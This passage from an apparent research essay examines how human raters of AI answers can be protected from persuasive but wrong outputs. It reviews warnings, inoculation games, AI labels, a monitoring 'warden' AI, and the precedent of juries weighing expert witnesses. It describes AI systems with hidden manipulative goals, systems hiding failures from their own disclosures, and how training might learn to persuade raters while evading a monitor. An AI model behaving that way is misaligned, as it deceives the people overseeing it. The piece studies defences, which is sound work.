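Raters who pass such tests won't be typical of the people who use AI systems. They will know more about the subjects tested, and they probably enjoy difficult thinking more than most people. This doesn't matter when they judge whether two drugs interact, because the answer doesn't depend on who is asked, but it does when they judge how blunt an answer should be, whether a joke is offensive or how much detail a worried patient wants. Here a developer needs to know what its users prefer, and different groups of raters can prefer different things. For example, Arena's voters and Community Alignment's annotators differed in what they preferred when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

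A developer can reduce this drawback by having selected raters judge whether answers are correct and a broad sample of people judge their tone and usefulness, preferably after the incorrect answers have been removed. A persuasive answer could still seem more useful to the broad sample than it is. But the selected raters, who are a small and unusual group, would no longer be judging questions they have no special ability to answer.

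Planted items can also let the developer's own opinions influence which raters are selected. A contested political question has no known answer, so a developer that marks one side as correct will select raters who share its view and record their agreement as good judgement.

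## Trials of defences: warnings, inoculation, disclosure and assistants

A developer could try to make its existing raters harder to fool instead of looking for raters who resist persuasion. Some methods change the task, such as asking raters later or adding an opposing adviser. Researchers have also tried to protect people without changing the task, by warning them, training them, labelling AI text, or giving them a second AI that monitors the first. Several of these defences reduce persuasion, but there is little evidence that they improve judgement. The main exception is the second AI, though the AIs it monitored in the trials were unusually easy to catch.

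### The same test for every defence

A defence can make people accept fewer false claims without making them better at recognizing them. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people accepted about 82% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones when Claude argued for them. Suppose a warning made these people stricter by 0.4 standard deviations, just enough to cancel the extra readiness to say yes that Claude had caused. They would then accept only 30% of wrong answers, so in a trial that used only wrong answers, the warning would appear to cut successful deception by a third. But they would also accept only 70% of right answers, and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) would still be 1.06.

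Extra strictness has some value for thumbs-up ratings. In this example, it raises the likelihood ratio of an acceptance from 1.8 to 2.4, although rejections become weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. But RLHF relies mainly on comparisons, which don't involve an approval threshold, so a defence has to improve discrimination to be much use there.

Testing people on both true and false items can still mislead researchers if they only subtract one average from the other. In the quiz example, the gap between the acceptance rates grows from 37.5 to 40.4 points, even though discrimination hasn't changed. The psychologist Philip Higham and his colleagues argue that differences in average ratings have misled misinformation researchers in this way. They recommend measures such as the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area is the chance that someone rates a random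 true item above a random false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination.

### Forewarning

A forewarning tells people that someone is about to try to change their minds. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined experiments that warned people shortly before a message they disagreed with. In 17 comparisons with people who heard the same message without a warning, the warning reduced persuasion by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who was warned would be less persuaded than a randomly chosen person who wasn't about 61% of the time.

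One explanation is that people resent being told what to think and resist to assert their freedom. If so, a warning should work best when it mentions the intent to persuade, but Wood and Quinn found that warnings about the topic and the speaker's position worked about as well. They favour another explanation, that a warning prompts people to think of reasons for their own view and objections to the other side. The protection disappeared when researchers distracted people between the warning and the message, and it seemed to grow when researchers asked them to write down their thoughts.

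Warnings also worked better when people had a stake in the issue. Six experiments compared topics that affected participants directly, such as a university rule that would start immediately, with topics that didn't. The warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations on topics that affected participants and by 0.01 on the others.

Warnings may therefore do little for raters. The woman comparing two answers about ibuprofen has no opinion to defend and won't be taking the drugs, and if she is also in a hurry, she may not think of any objections. A rater who does look for reasons to keep her own view will become more accurate only if that view was right. Wood and Quinn found no significant link between the strength of a message's arguments and the effect of a warning. If warnings had made people better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, they should have increased resistance to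 weak arguments more, although 17 comparisons could easily miss such a difference.

Warnings can temporarily backfire. When researchers measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, people had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they were about to hear, especially if they expected to hear it from an expert. Wood and Quinn think people gave way early to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message, so it probably matters little to a rater who reads the answer straight away.

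Clayton and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether warnings help people tell true news headlines from false ones. They found that a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both, according to *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023).

### Warnings about AI

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning, written for conversations with language models, that the models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political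 questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle.

Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, but that figure depends on how they combine the results. When they averaged the effects in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, so this is a reduction of about a quarter. The 8.4-point average is itself very uncertain, with a range from 0.5 to 16.3. The warnings almost certainly helped people resist, but we can't be sure that they halved the AI's influence.

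Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue. This made no detectable difference, perhaps because the AI's position was obvious once it started arguing.

The experiments can't show whether the warning improved discrimination, because the political questions had no correct answers. Someone who ignored every argument would have counted as well protected. Trust in generative AI didn't fall significantly, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. But someone can trust AI as much as before and still ignore everything it says in a conversation that began with a warning. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether people can resist manipulative AI and still benefit from accurate AI.

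Even an imperfect warning could help raters make comparisons if it led them to give less weight to persuasive wording. But persuasive wording is a useful clue when it tracks quality closely enough, so the same warning could make ratings more accurate for one system and less accurate for another.

Raters would also see the warning far more often than participants in an experiment do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in language models, cites research on why people get used to computer security warnings. Raters could come to ignore a notice above every answer in the same way.

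### Inoculation

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed a more active kind of preparation, which he compared to vaccination. People see a weakened version of an argument they may meet later, with a refutation, so they can practise resisting it. To prepare the ibuprofen rater, a developer could tell her that some answers dismiss the danger by saying that the two drugs act on different systems in the body, then explain that both can affect the kidneys.

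This would probably help her with that mistake, but the developer has to know about it in advance, and could then simply correct the answer. Inoculation is more useful if it protects people against arguments they haven't seen. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found robust effects that extended to arguments the training hadn't covered.

More recent training tries to provide this broader protection by teaching people to recognize manipulative techniques. More than a million people have played the online game *Bad News*, in which players try to build a following by spreading misinformation. They learn to impersonate people, stir up emotions, deepen divisions, discredit opponents, promote conspiracy theories and provoke outrage. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* also describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulation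 techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users.

Early results seemed to show that the game *Bad News* worked. In *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020), 196 people judged 18 fake headlines before and after playing *Bad News* or an unrelated game. The *Bad News* players became better at spotting the manipulation techniques in the headlines. But people who had only become more suspicious of all headlines would also have scored better on fake ones.

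Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used ROC curves to reanalyse five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, including people's ratings of true news. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games made people more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true from false. In Basol and colleagues' experiment, for example, *Bad News* made players 0.47 standard deviations more sceptical, while its effect on their ability to tell true from false was 0.09 and could have been due to chance.

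*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023), by Graham, Skov and colleagues, reports similar results from four replications by teams of psychology students, who tested more true posts than the original researchers had. In all four, the game lowered belief in false posts, but it lowered belief in true ones by the same or nearly the same amount.

Extra scepticism can do more harm than good when most of what people read is true. Similarly, if a developer's system usually answers correctly, more sceptical raters would wrongly reject many good answers and catch only a few more bad ones.

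### The replies from inoculation researchers

In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues responded by adding exercises to inoculation games. The exercises told players whether their judgements were right. In an experiment with 2,558 people, discrimination improved by only 0.06 standard deviations among those who played *Bad News* and did the exercises, and it did not improve among those who only played. Scepticism also rose less among those who did the exercises.

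Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) dispute the criticism. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, they reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people, using the kind of analysis the critics had demanded, and report that games and videos both consistently improve discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes these as the inoculation researchers' own experiments. That doesn't make the result wrong, and a sample this large can reveal improvements that a study of 200 people would miss.

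A large sample can't correct for a flawed design. One of the most impressive results for the *Bad News* game came from 1,002 people in India, whose ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so scores may have improved because the second set was easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and varied which set came first. Participants' ability to tell the headlines apart barely changed (0.04 standard deviations), and the data were about ten times as likely if the game had no effect as if it had one. The participants didn't become more sceptical either.

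The new study was designed to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it can't rule out a smaller improvement. On the available evidence, inoculation games may improve discrimination a little, but they more reliably increase scepticism.

Feedback is probably the more promising part for raters. Jones and colleagues found that experience with an unreliable AI protected students only if they learned the correct answers. But Leder and colleagues' experiment produced only a small improvement, so adding practice doesn't guarantee a large benefit. A developer could show raters persuasive wrong answers with the errors marked, along with equally well-argued right answers, then test the raters on new examples of both. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* similarly argues that people need to experience AI failures, not just hear about them.

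A lesson about social media techniques such as impersonation and provoking outrage is less likely to help with the wrong answer about ibuprofen. That answer uses neither technique, and the system that wrote it may not have been trying to mislead.

The effects of training also fade unless people get reminders. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* cites evidence that the effects of playing *Bad News* can last up to 13 weeks if players get regular "booster shots". In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, the benefits of a brief lesson remained after seven days, but those of a more elaborate five-day game had disappeared by the follow-up. Fading may be less of a problem for professional raters, since developers can retrain them at any time.

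### Disclosure

Gallegos and colleagues found in a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* paper that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Such labels are supposed to help people judge AI text more carefully.

Conversations give much the same result. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that an AI could reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human. Its success therefore didn't depend on AI's reputation for being neutral or knowledgeable. Quiz takers who mistook a human persuader for an AI were also no less likely to comply.

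If people respond mainly to the arguments, it makes sense that labelling an answer as machine-written has little effect. This could be good or bad for accuracy. Ignoring the label on a true and well-supported answer is not a mistake, and people who reject answers because a machine wrote them will reject good ones along with bad ones.

Disclosure is unlikely to help raters much, because they already know that an AI wrote everything they read. A label that appears on every answer can't help them tell which answers are better.

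Disclosure can help raters tell good work from bad only if its content varies with quality. For example, raters could check the work using a log of which tests an agent ran and which failed, or links to the source for each claim in an answer. This information would have to come from something other than the system's own account, because a system that gains approval by hiding failures can also leave them out of its disclosures.

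Telling people about an adviser's motive is harder to dismiss, because motives can differ between advisers. But the warning and "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment helped readers identify the promoted books more than they changed which books readers picked, so people can know about a bias without correcting for it in their choices.

### A second AI as an adviser

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that responds to the AI's messages. A second language model, the warden, reads the conversation as it happens. After each message from the first AI, it either stays silent or sends the user a private note explaining what looks suspicious and suggesting what to do. It can't block messages or see the first AI's private reasoning. Unlike a debate opponent, it has no assigned answer to defend.

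The researchers recruited 120 people, who each discussed four decisions with an AI: which of two job candidates to hire, which folders a coding agent could open, which business strategy to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or buy a fund with high fees. In the other two, it helped honestly. Half of the design had a warden throughout, and the other half had none. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older, weaker model.

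The adversary succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden also reduced how often people made the right decision with help from honest AI systems, by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

| Decision | Fall in the adversary's success | What happened with an honest AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 45 pp | Some people became too worried about the worst case |
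| File access | 39 pp | People often offered specific files instead of a whole folder |
| Board pitch | 38 pp | People chose the better strategy more often |
| Hiring | 19 pp (could be chance) | The warden often mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |

These results are the best evidence of discrimination for any of the defences. If the warden had only made people stricter, by enough to cut the adversary's success from 65.4% to 30.4%, an honest AI that had succeeded 90% of the time would have fallen to about 65%, and one that had succeeded 95% of the time to about 77%. The actual loss was only 8.6 points. Unless the honest AI systems had succeeded almost every time without a warden, people must have become better at telling good advice from bad. This is a rough calculation from averages over four quite different decisions.

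### Why the warden worked, and where it might fail

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models played the users. The warden reduced the adversary's success from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also reduced honest AI systems' success by 14.8 points. With the warden, the simulated users' statistically adjusted d′ rose from about 1.9 to about 2.4.

Adversaries succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concerns in its notes than when it could only send a fixed notice of risk. Telling the simulated users to be sceptical worked fairly well, but several of the wardens did better. These results suggest that a specific objection helps more than a general warning, which would make sense if it gives the user something to check. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, and nobody has tested the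 fixed notice on humans.

A warden doesn't have to be as capable as the AI it watches. In the simulations, adversaries succeeded 13.5% of the time against wardens no stronger than the user's model and 10.8% of the time against wardens as strong as the adversary. This is encouraging for developers who must supervise systems more capable than their checking tools. However, the adversaries' basic instructions didn't mention a warden, and nobody had trained them to get past one. If a developer trains a system on the choices of raters who have a warden, the training will reward whatever persuades the rater without prompting a warning from the warden.

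The wardens also had fairly obvious behaviour to look for. Their instructions listed false urgency, guilt, escalating pressure and suspicious claims, and the adversaries often used these tactics. In one conversation about the board pitch, the warden pointed out that the AI was using guilt and peer pressure. A calm, well-organized answer with the wrong fact about ibuprofen would give a warden much less to detect. If the warden had learned the same wrong fact, its silence might reassure the rater.

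The warden helped least in the hiring task, which most resembles a rater's work because people compared two written profiles. An honest comparison has to mention the weaknesses of both options, which can look like an attempt to steer the choice, and a rater would face this problem constantly.

File access is the case most like approving an AI agent's work, and it had better results. The user had to approve a request, the risk was specific, and the warden could explain that a website project doesn't need access to someone's whole home directory. Wardens may therefore help users more when they are approving an agent's actions than when they are judging which of two explanations is true.

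People who used the warden rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, which is a risk when the warden is wrong. If every rater gets advice from the same warden, they may all share its mistakes. The developer would also be recording a mixture of human and AI judgement as human approval. The developer could limit both problems by recording each rater's choice before and after she sees the warden's note, then checking on planted items whether the changes were improvements.

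An assistant that checks the work might help raters more than one that looks for manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues cite McAleese and colleagues' *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) on training models to criticize other models' output in areas such as coding. If an assistant reports which line of a program fails, the rater can test that claim whether or not anyone was trying to persuade her.

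| Defence | Best evidence | Effect on discrimination | Tested on raters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General forewarning | 17 comparisons in a 2003 meta-analysis, with persuasion down by 0.38 standard deviations | Not measured there; a similar warning lowered belief in both true and false headlines | No |
| Warning about AI persuasion | Two experiments with 3,208 people, with attitude change down by roughly a quarter to a half | Unknown, because the questions had no correct answers | No |
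| Inoculation games and videos | 33 experiments with 37,025 people, and critical reanalyses of some of the same research | Disputed; greater scepticism is better established | No |
| Inoculation game with feedback | One experiment with 2,558 people | Improved by 0.06 standard deviations | No |
| AI-authorship labels | An experiment with labelled messages, and conspiracy dialogues with a supposedly human partner | Unknown, but a label on every answer can't separate good from bad | No |
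| Advisory assistant | One experiment with 120 people and four decisions | Probably improved when the AI had instructions to manipulate; unknown for honest mistakes | No, though the file-access task involved approving an agent's request |

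## Juries and expert witnesses as a precedent

Courts have long asked laypeople to judge experts who know more than they do, and have developed protections against testimony that is persuasive but wrong. Research on real trials suggests that juries usually manage to judge expert testimony adequately. In mock trials, though, jurors often miss basic flaws in scientific evidence, and hearing from an opposing expert can make them distrust good and bad testimony alike. Judges also screen expert evidence before a jury hears it, a step AI developers could copy.

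### What a jury can go on

In 1901 the American lawyer Learned Hand, later a famous judge, pointed out that courts call experts because jurors don't know the subject, yet when two experts disagree, those same jurors have to decide which one is right. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) gives the lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup as a modern example. Jurors heard scientists disagree about whether Roundup had caused the plaintiffs' cancer, and some juries found for the plaintiffs and others for the manufacturer.

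A juror who can't assess an expert witness's science can still consider his qualifications, his manner, how clearly he explains things, his fee, whether he contradicts himself, and what the other side's expert says about him. These clues have some value. A large fee gives him a motive to please whoever hired him, and if he contradicts himself, at least one of his statements is false. But a skilled witness can improve his manner and his explanations without improving his evidence.

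An expert could mislead a jury without saying anything false. According to Hans, people find a DNA match more impressive when an expert gives the probability of a chance match as 0.001 than as 1 in 1,000. They also tend to mistake a 1% chance that a random person would match for a 99% chance that the defendant is guilty. If 10,000 other people could have committed the crime, about 100 of them would match by chance, so the match alone would prove very little.

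Jurors pay attention to motive. *The "Hired Gun" Effect*, by Cooper and Neuhaus, reports three experiments in which people disliked and disbelieved experts who earned high fees and testified often. In the third experiment, this reaction was most likely when the testimony was complex.

### Credentials and complexity

Complex testimony also makes jurors rely more on credentials, according to an experiment in *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996). Fifty-four adults watched an hour-long video of a fictional trial adapted from real ones. In it, a worker claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. A biochemist testified for him and an epidemiologist for the company.

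The researchers made four versions of the biochemist's testimony, all with the same content. In two, he had degrees from prestigious universities, taught at a similar one and had published 45 articles on cancer. In the other two, he had studied at obscure institutions, taught at a large state university and had published much less. In each pair, he spoke plainly in one version and used jargon in the other, such as "hepatomegaly" and "hepatomegalocytosis" for "liver disease". The company's expert always had strong credentials and used jargon.

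| The worker's expert | Jurors who sided with the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Jargon, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

The expert's credentials made a large difference when he used jargon but no significant difference when he spoke plainly. Cooper and colleagues conclude that people judge testimony by its content when they can follow it and by clues about the speaker when they can't.

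The verdicts are weaker evidence for this than the paper suggests. It gives a p-value of 0.001 for the gap between 91% and 64%, but each group had only 12 to 16 people. The percentages imply that about 11 of 12 jurors sided with the worker in one group and 10 of 16 in the other, and the same test on those numbers gives about 0.18. The estimates of causation are better evidence because they record how convinced each juror was. The mock jurors heard no cross-examination and didn't discuss the case with each other, so a real jury might have relied less on credentials.

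People found the prestigious expert's testimony more convincing when it used jargon and was harder to understand, although four graduate students in molecular biology had judged the plain version to contain equivalent information. Something similar may happen when an AI uses technical language to explain how two drugs act on different systems in the body. The AI has no degree, but a rater may take the language as a sign of expertise.

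### Flaws that jurors miss

A juror can understand every word of an expert's testimony and still not notice that the study behind it is badly designed. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews thirty years of research into this problem. She and her colleagues gave people descriptions of expert evidence and varied the quality of the research behind it. Some versions of a study lacked a control group. Others had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or let the experimenter's expectations influence the participants.

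Her overview lists all three flaws among those that jurors failed to recognize, but jurors have done a little better at noticing a missing control group. In a 2009 experiment by Bradley McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriella Núñez, 248 people eligible for jury service read about a child abuse trial in which the defence expert described his own study of witness memory. They rated the study lower when it lacked a control group than when it was sound, but not when it had a confound or a biased experimenter.

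Professional training didn't solve the problem. In another experiment, judges decided whether to admit a psychologist's testimony in a sexual harassment case, and the quality of her research didn't affect their decisions, according to Kovera's overview. Of the lawyers who read the same material, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, whether the study was good or bad. If the experiment had used only bad studies, the lawyers would have seemed very good at spotting them.

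### What an opposing expert adds

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court argued that cross-examination and contrary evidence would protect juries from bad science that a judge had admitted. Levett and Kovera tested part of this claim in 2008. As Hans describes, members of the public read a case summary in which a defence expert relied on either good or poor research, and some also read testimony from an opposing expert.

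The opposing expert biased the mock jurors against the defence expert, making them more sceptical even when the defence expert's research was good. The jurors could discriminate between good and poor research to some extent, and this ability stayed about the same when they heard the opposing expert. Their added scepticism isn't necessarily irrational, because a person who hears two experts disagree and can't tell who is right should probably become less sure of both.

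Opposing experts have had a larger effect in some other experiments. Hans reports that a defence expert could cancel out the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to support a conclusion, or that it excluded the defendant. General testimony about error rates in fingerprint analysis was less effective. These results can't show that jurors became more accurate, because discounting the prosecution's evidence helps a jury only if that evidence deserved less weight.

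The most encouraging result comes from a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera. According to Kovera's overview, an opposing expert helped jurors distinguish reliable from unreliable evidence when he used a visual demonstration to show them the study's flaws and explain why they mattered. Scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable or that a study hadn't measured what it claimed to measure.

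These findings may explain why opposing advisers helped more in the AI debate experiments than in Levett and Kovera's mock trial. The judge could check a passage that a debater quoted from the story, but a mock juror who heard an expert call a study unsound had only that expert's word for it.

### Evidence from real juries

Mock trials isolate particular mistakes, but they leave out much of what helps a real jury. In 2003 Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Hans published interviews with 55 jurors from seven civil trials. The jurors said they had considered what the experts said as well as who the experts were. But people can't always tell what influenced them, and jurors have an obvious motive to describe their reasoning as careful.

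Observations of jurors at work partly answer this objection. Arizona allows jurors to submit written questions to witnesses, and Shari Seidman Diamond and her colleagues studied fifty civil trials there. Hans reports that jurors put 257 questions to experts. Only 5.8% concerned credentials or experience, while a third concerned causation, so jurors clearly engaged with the content. But experts usually describe their credentials at the start of their testimony, so a juror who relied on credentials would have had little reason to ask about them.

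Another way to assess juries is to ask the judge in each trial, who has heard the same evidence, what verdict he would have reached alone. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel did this for *The American Jury* (1966) and found that judges and juries agreed in 78% of both criminal and civil trials. Theodore Eisenberg and his colleagues partly repeated the study in 2005 with more recent criminal trials and found about the same rate of agreement. When judge and jury disagreed in a criminal case, the jury usually favored acquittal, which suggests that juries demand stronger proof than judges do.

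Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If judges convicted 80% of defendants and juries convicted 70%, unrelated verdicts would still agree 62% of the time.

Agreement is also different from accuracy. If every case has one correct verdict, either the judge or the jury was wrong in each of the 22% of trials where they disagreed, so their average error rate is at least 11%. It could be much higher, because both may have been wrong in many of the trials where they agreed.

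Hans points out that judges and juries disagreed about as often in simple trials as in complex ones. If juries often erred because they couldn't follow the evidence, she argues, they should have disagreed with judges more often in complex trials. This is reasonable evidence that juries do about as well as judges, but weaker evidence that they get complex science right, since the same expert may mislead both. Only about 7% of federal judges majored in science or technology, and the judges in Kovera's experiment missed the same flaws as jurors. A developer who measures how often two raters agree has the same problem if one persuasive answer can fool them both.

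Richard Lempert examined thirteen complex trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely, and rated how defensible each verdict was rather than using judges as the standard. By Hans's account, Lempert considered eleven verdicts highly or moderately defensible and two hard to defend. These are one scholar's ratings of a small and unusual sample, but the cases show how a jury can go wrong for reasons that have little to do with its competence. In an asbestos trial with several plaintiffs, an expert testified that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies, and without that information the jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one.

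### Screening before persuasion

Since jurors can't always discount bad science, courts try to exclude some of it. From the 1920s, many American judges admitted scientific evidence only if the relevant scientific community generally accepted it. Under the broader test in *Daubert*, federal judges must decide whether expert evidence is reliable and relevant. They can consider whether the theory is falsifiable, whether other scientists have reviewed the research, how often the method produces errors and whether scientists generally accept it. A 1999 decision confirmed that judges must screen all expert testimony, scientific or not.

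Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment states explicitly that whoever offers the testimony must show the judge that it more likely than not meets these requirements. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the rule was amended because many courts had treated the requirements as questions of how much weight the evidence deserved. A judge who does that admits doubtful testimony and leaves the jury to discount it, which mock jurors do badly.

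Screening depends on the skill of the person who does it, as Kovera's experiments with judges show. But a judge has some advantages over a jury. A judge can hear arguments about a method before trial, ask for its error rate, and exclude testimony without deciding who should win. An AI developer can do more, because it can often run a program or check an answer against a trusted source before a rater sees either.

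### AI evidence without a witness

Rule 702 covers AI output when an expert witness relies on it, but may not apply when the output reaches the jury without an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) quotes a warning from law professor Jeffrey Bellin that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. The officer couldn't explain how ChatGPT reached that conclusion, and a lawyer can't cross-examine ChatGPT.

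A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence. In May 2025, the federal evidence committee voted 8 to 1 to publish a draft. The Justice Department dissented, arguing that existing rules were sufficient, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes other critics' fears that the draft would cover routine evidence such as location data, or favour parties who could afford technical experts. Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association consider the problem urgent because courts already face it, especially in criminal cases.

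In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to move it forward yet. It planned to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting, and the new version would need another round of public comment. Bellin says the original proposal did not survive its comment period, which is fair, although the committee hasn't abandoned the idea. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

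The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output. Under the accompanying note, a judge should usually find the method unproven if nobody can explain this. An expert could still establish its reliability, the note adds, by describing the system's training and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. In exceptional cases the judge could accept other proof without an expert. The draft therefore gives much more weight to how often the system has been right under similar conditions than to how convincing its output is. Developers can measure how often a system is right by testing it on questions whose answers they know.

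### How far the comparison with raters holds

Learned Hand's paradox applies almost unchanged to raters who judge subjects they don't know. They also have fewer clues than jurors. Someone who votes on an anonymous leaderboard doesn't know which company built each system, and she can't consider the fee or career behind an answer as a juror can with an expert witness. She can use the wording, any contradictions, and the rival answer if there is one.

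Raters have some advantages over jurors, though. A developer can recruit pharmacists to judge answers about drugs, whereas Cooper and colleagues note that American trial lawyers often reject potential jurors who have relevant knowledge. Raters can sometimes use a search engine, while judges normally tell jurors not to look anything up.

A rater has no one to cross-examine the AI for her. If she is comparing two finished answers, she usually can't ask questions about them either. A chatbot user can ask follow-up questions, but she has to think of them without the help a trial lawyer can get from his own expert. Cross-examination failed to expose many flaws in mock trials, so raters may lose less from its absence than lawyers would expect.

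Raters also usually judge alone, so they can't learn from each other as jurors can. In a mock-jury experiment on DNA evidence, Hans and her colleagues tested people's knowledge of the science before and after they deliberated, and those with less formal education gained the most from the discussion. Diamond observed that the Arizona jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence. Discussion doesn't always help, though. It made the judges in Carro and colleagues' AI debates more confident but no more accurate.

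The burden of proof gives jurors another protection. If neither expert convinces them, they can find that the plaintiff hasn't proved his case. A rater comparing two wrong answers can do the equivalent only if the developer lets her reject both.

A human expert testifies under oath and, if he lies, risks his reputation and in extreme cases prosecution. An AI system faces no such consequences. RLHF penalizes an answer that loses a comparison, but it doesn't penalize a false claim that the rater doesn't notice, and it rewards the claim if it helps the answer win.

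The largest difference between juries and human raters is that raters' judgments train the AI system they are judging. A jury's verdict settles one case and doesn't change how the expert thinks, although it can affect whether lawyers hire him again. Suppose 100 persuasive experts each win 60% of their cases, 100 plainer ones win 50%, all are equally accurate, and no lawyer hires an expert who has ever lost. After five cases each, about 8 of the persuasive experts and 3 of the plainer ones would still have work, so roughly 71% of the remaining experts would be persuasive. Real lawyers are less strict, and the process takes years. RLHF applies the same kind of selection to thousands of comparisons at once and changes how the system answers everyone.

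This makes the timing of screening more important for developers than for courts. If a judge wrongly admits bad testimony, it may cause one wrong verdict, which an appeal can sometimes correct. But if raters compare unchecked answers, the system may learn whatever made the wrong ones win, and checking its answers after training won't undo that. To get the protection Rule 702 is meant to give a jury, the developer has to remove answers that fail its checks before raters see them. Raters can then reward persuasive wording only among answers that have passed, though the system may also learn to satisfy the checks without being right.
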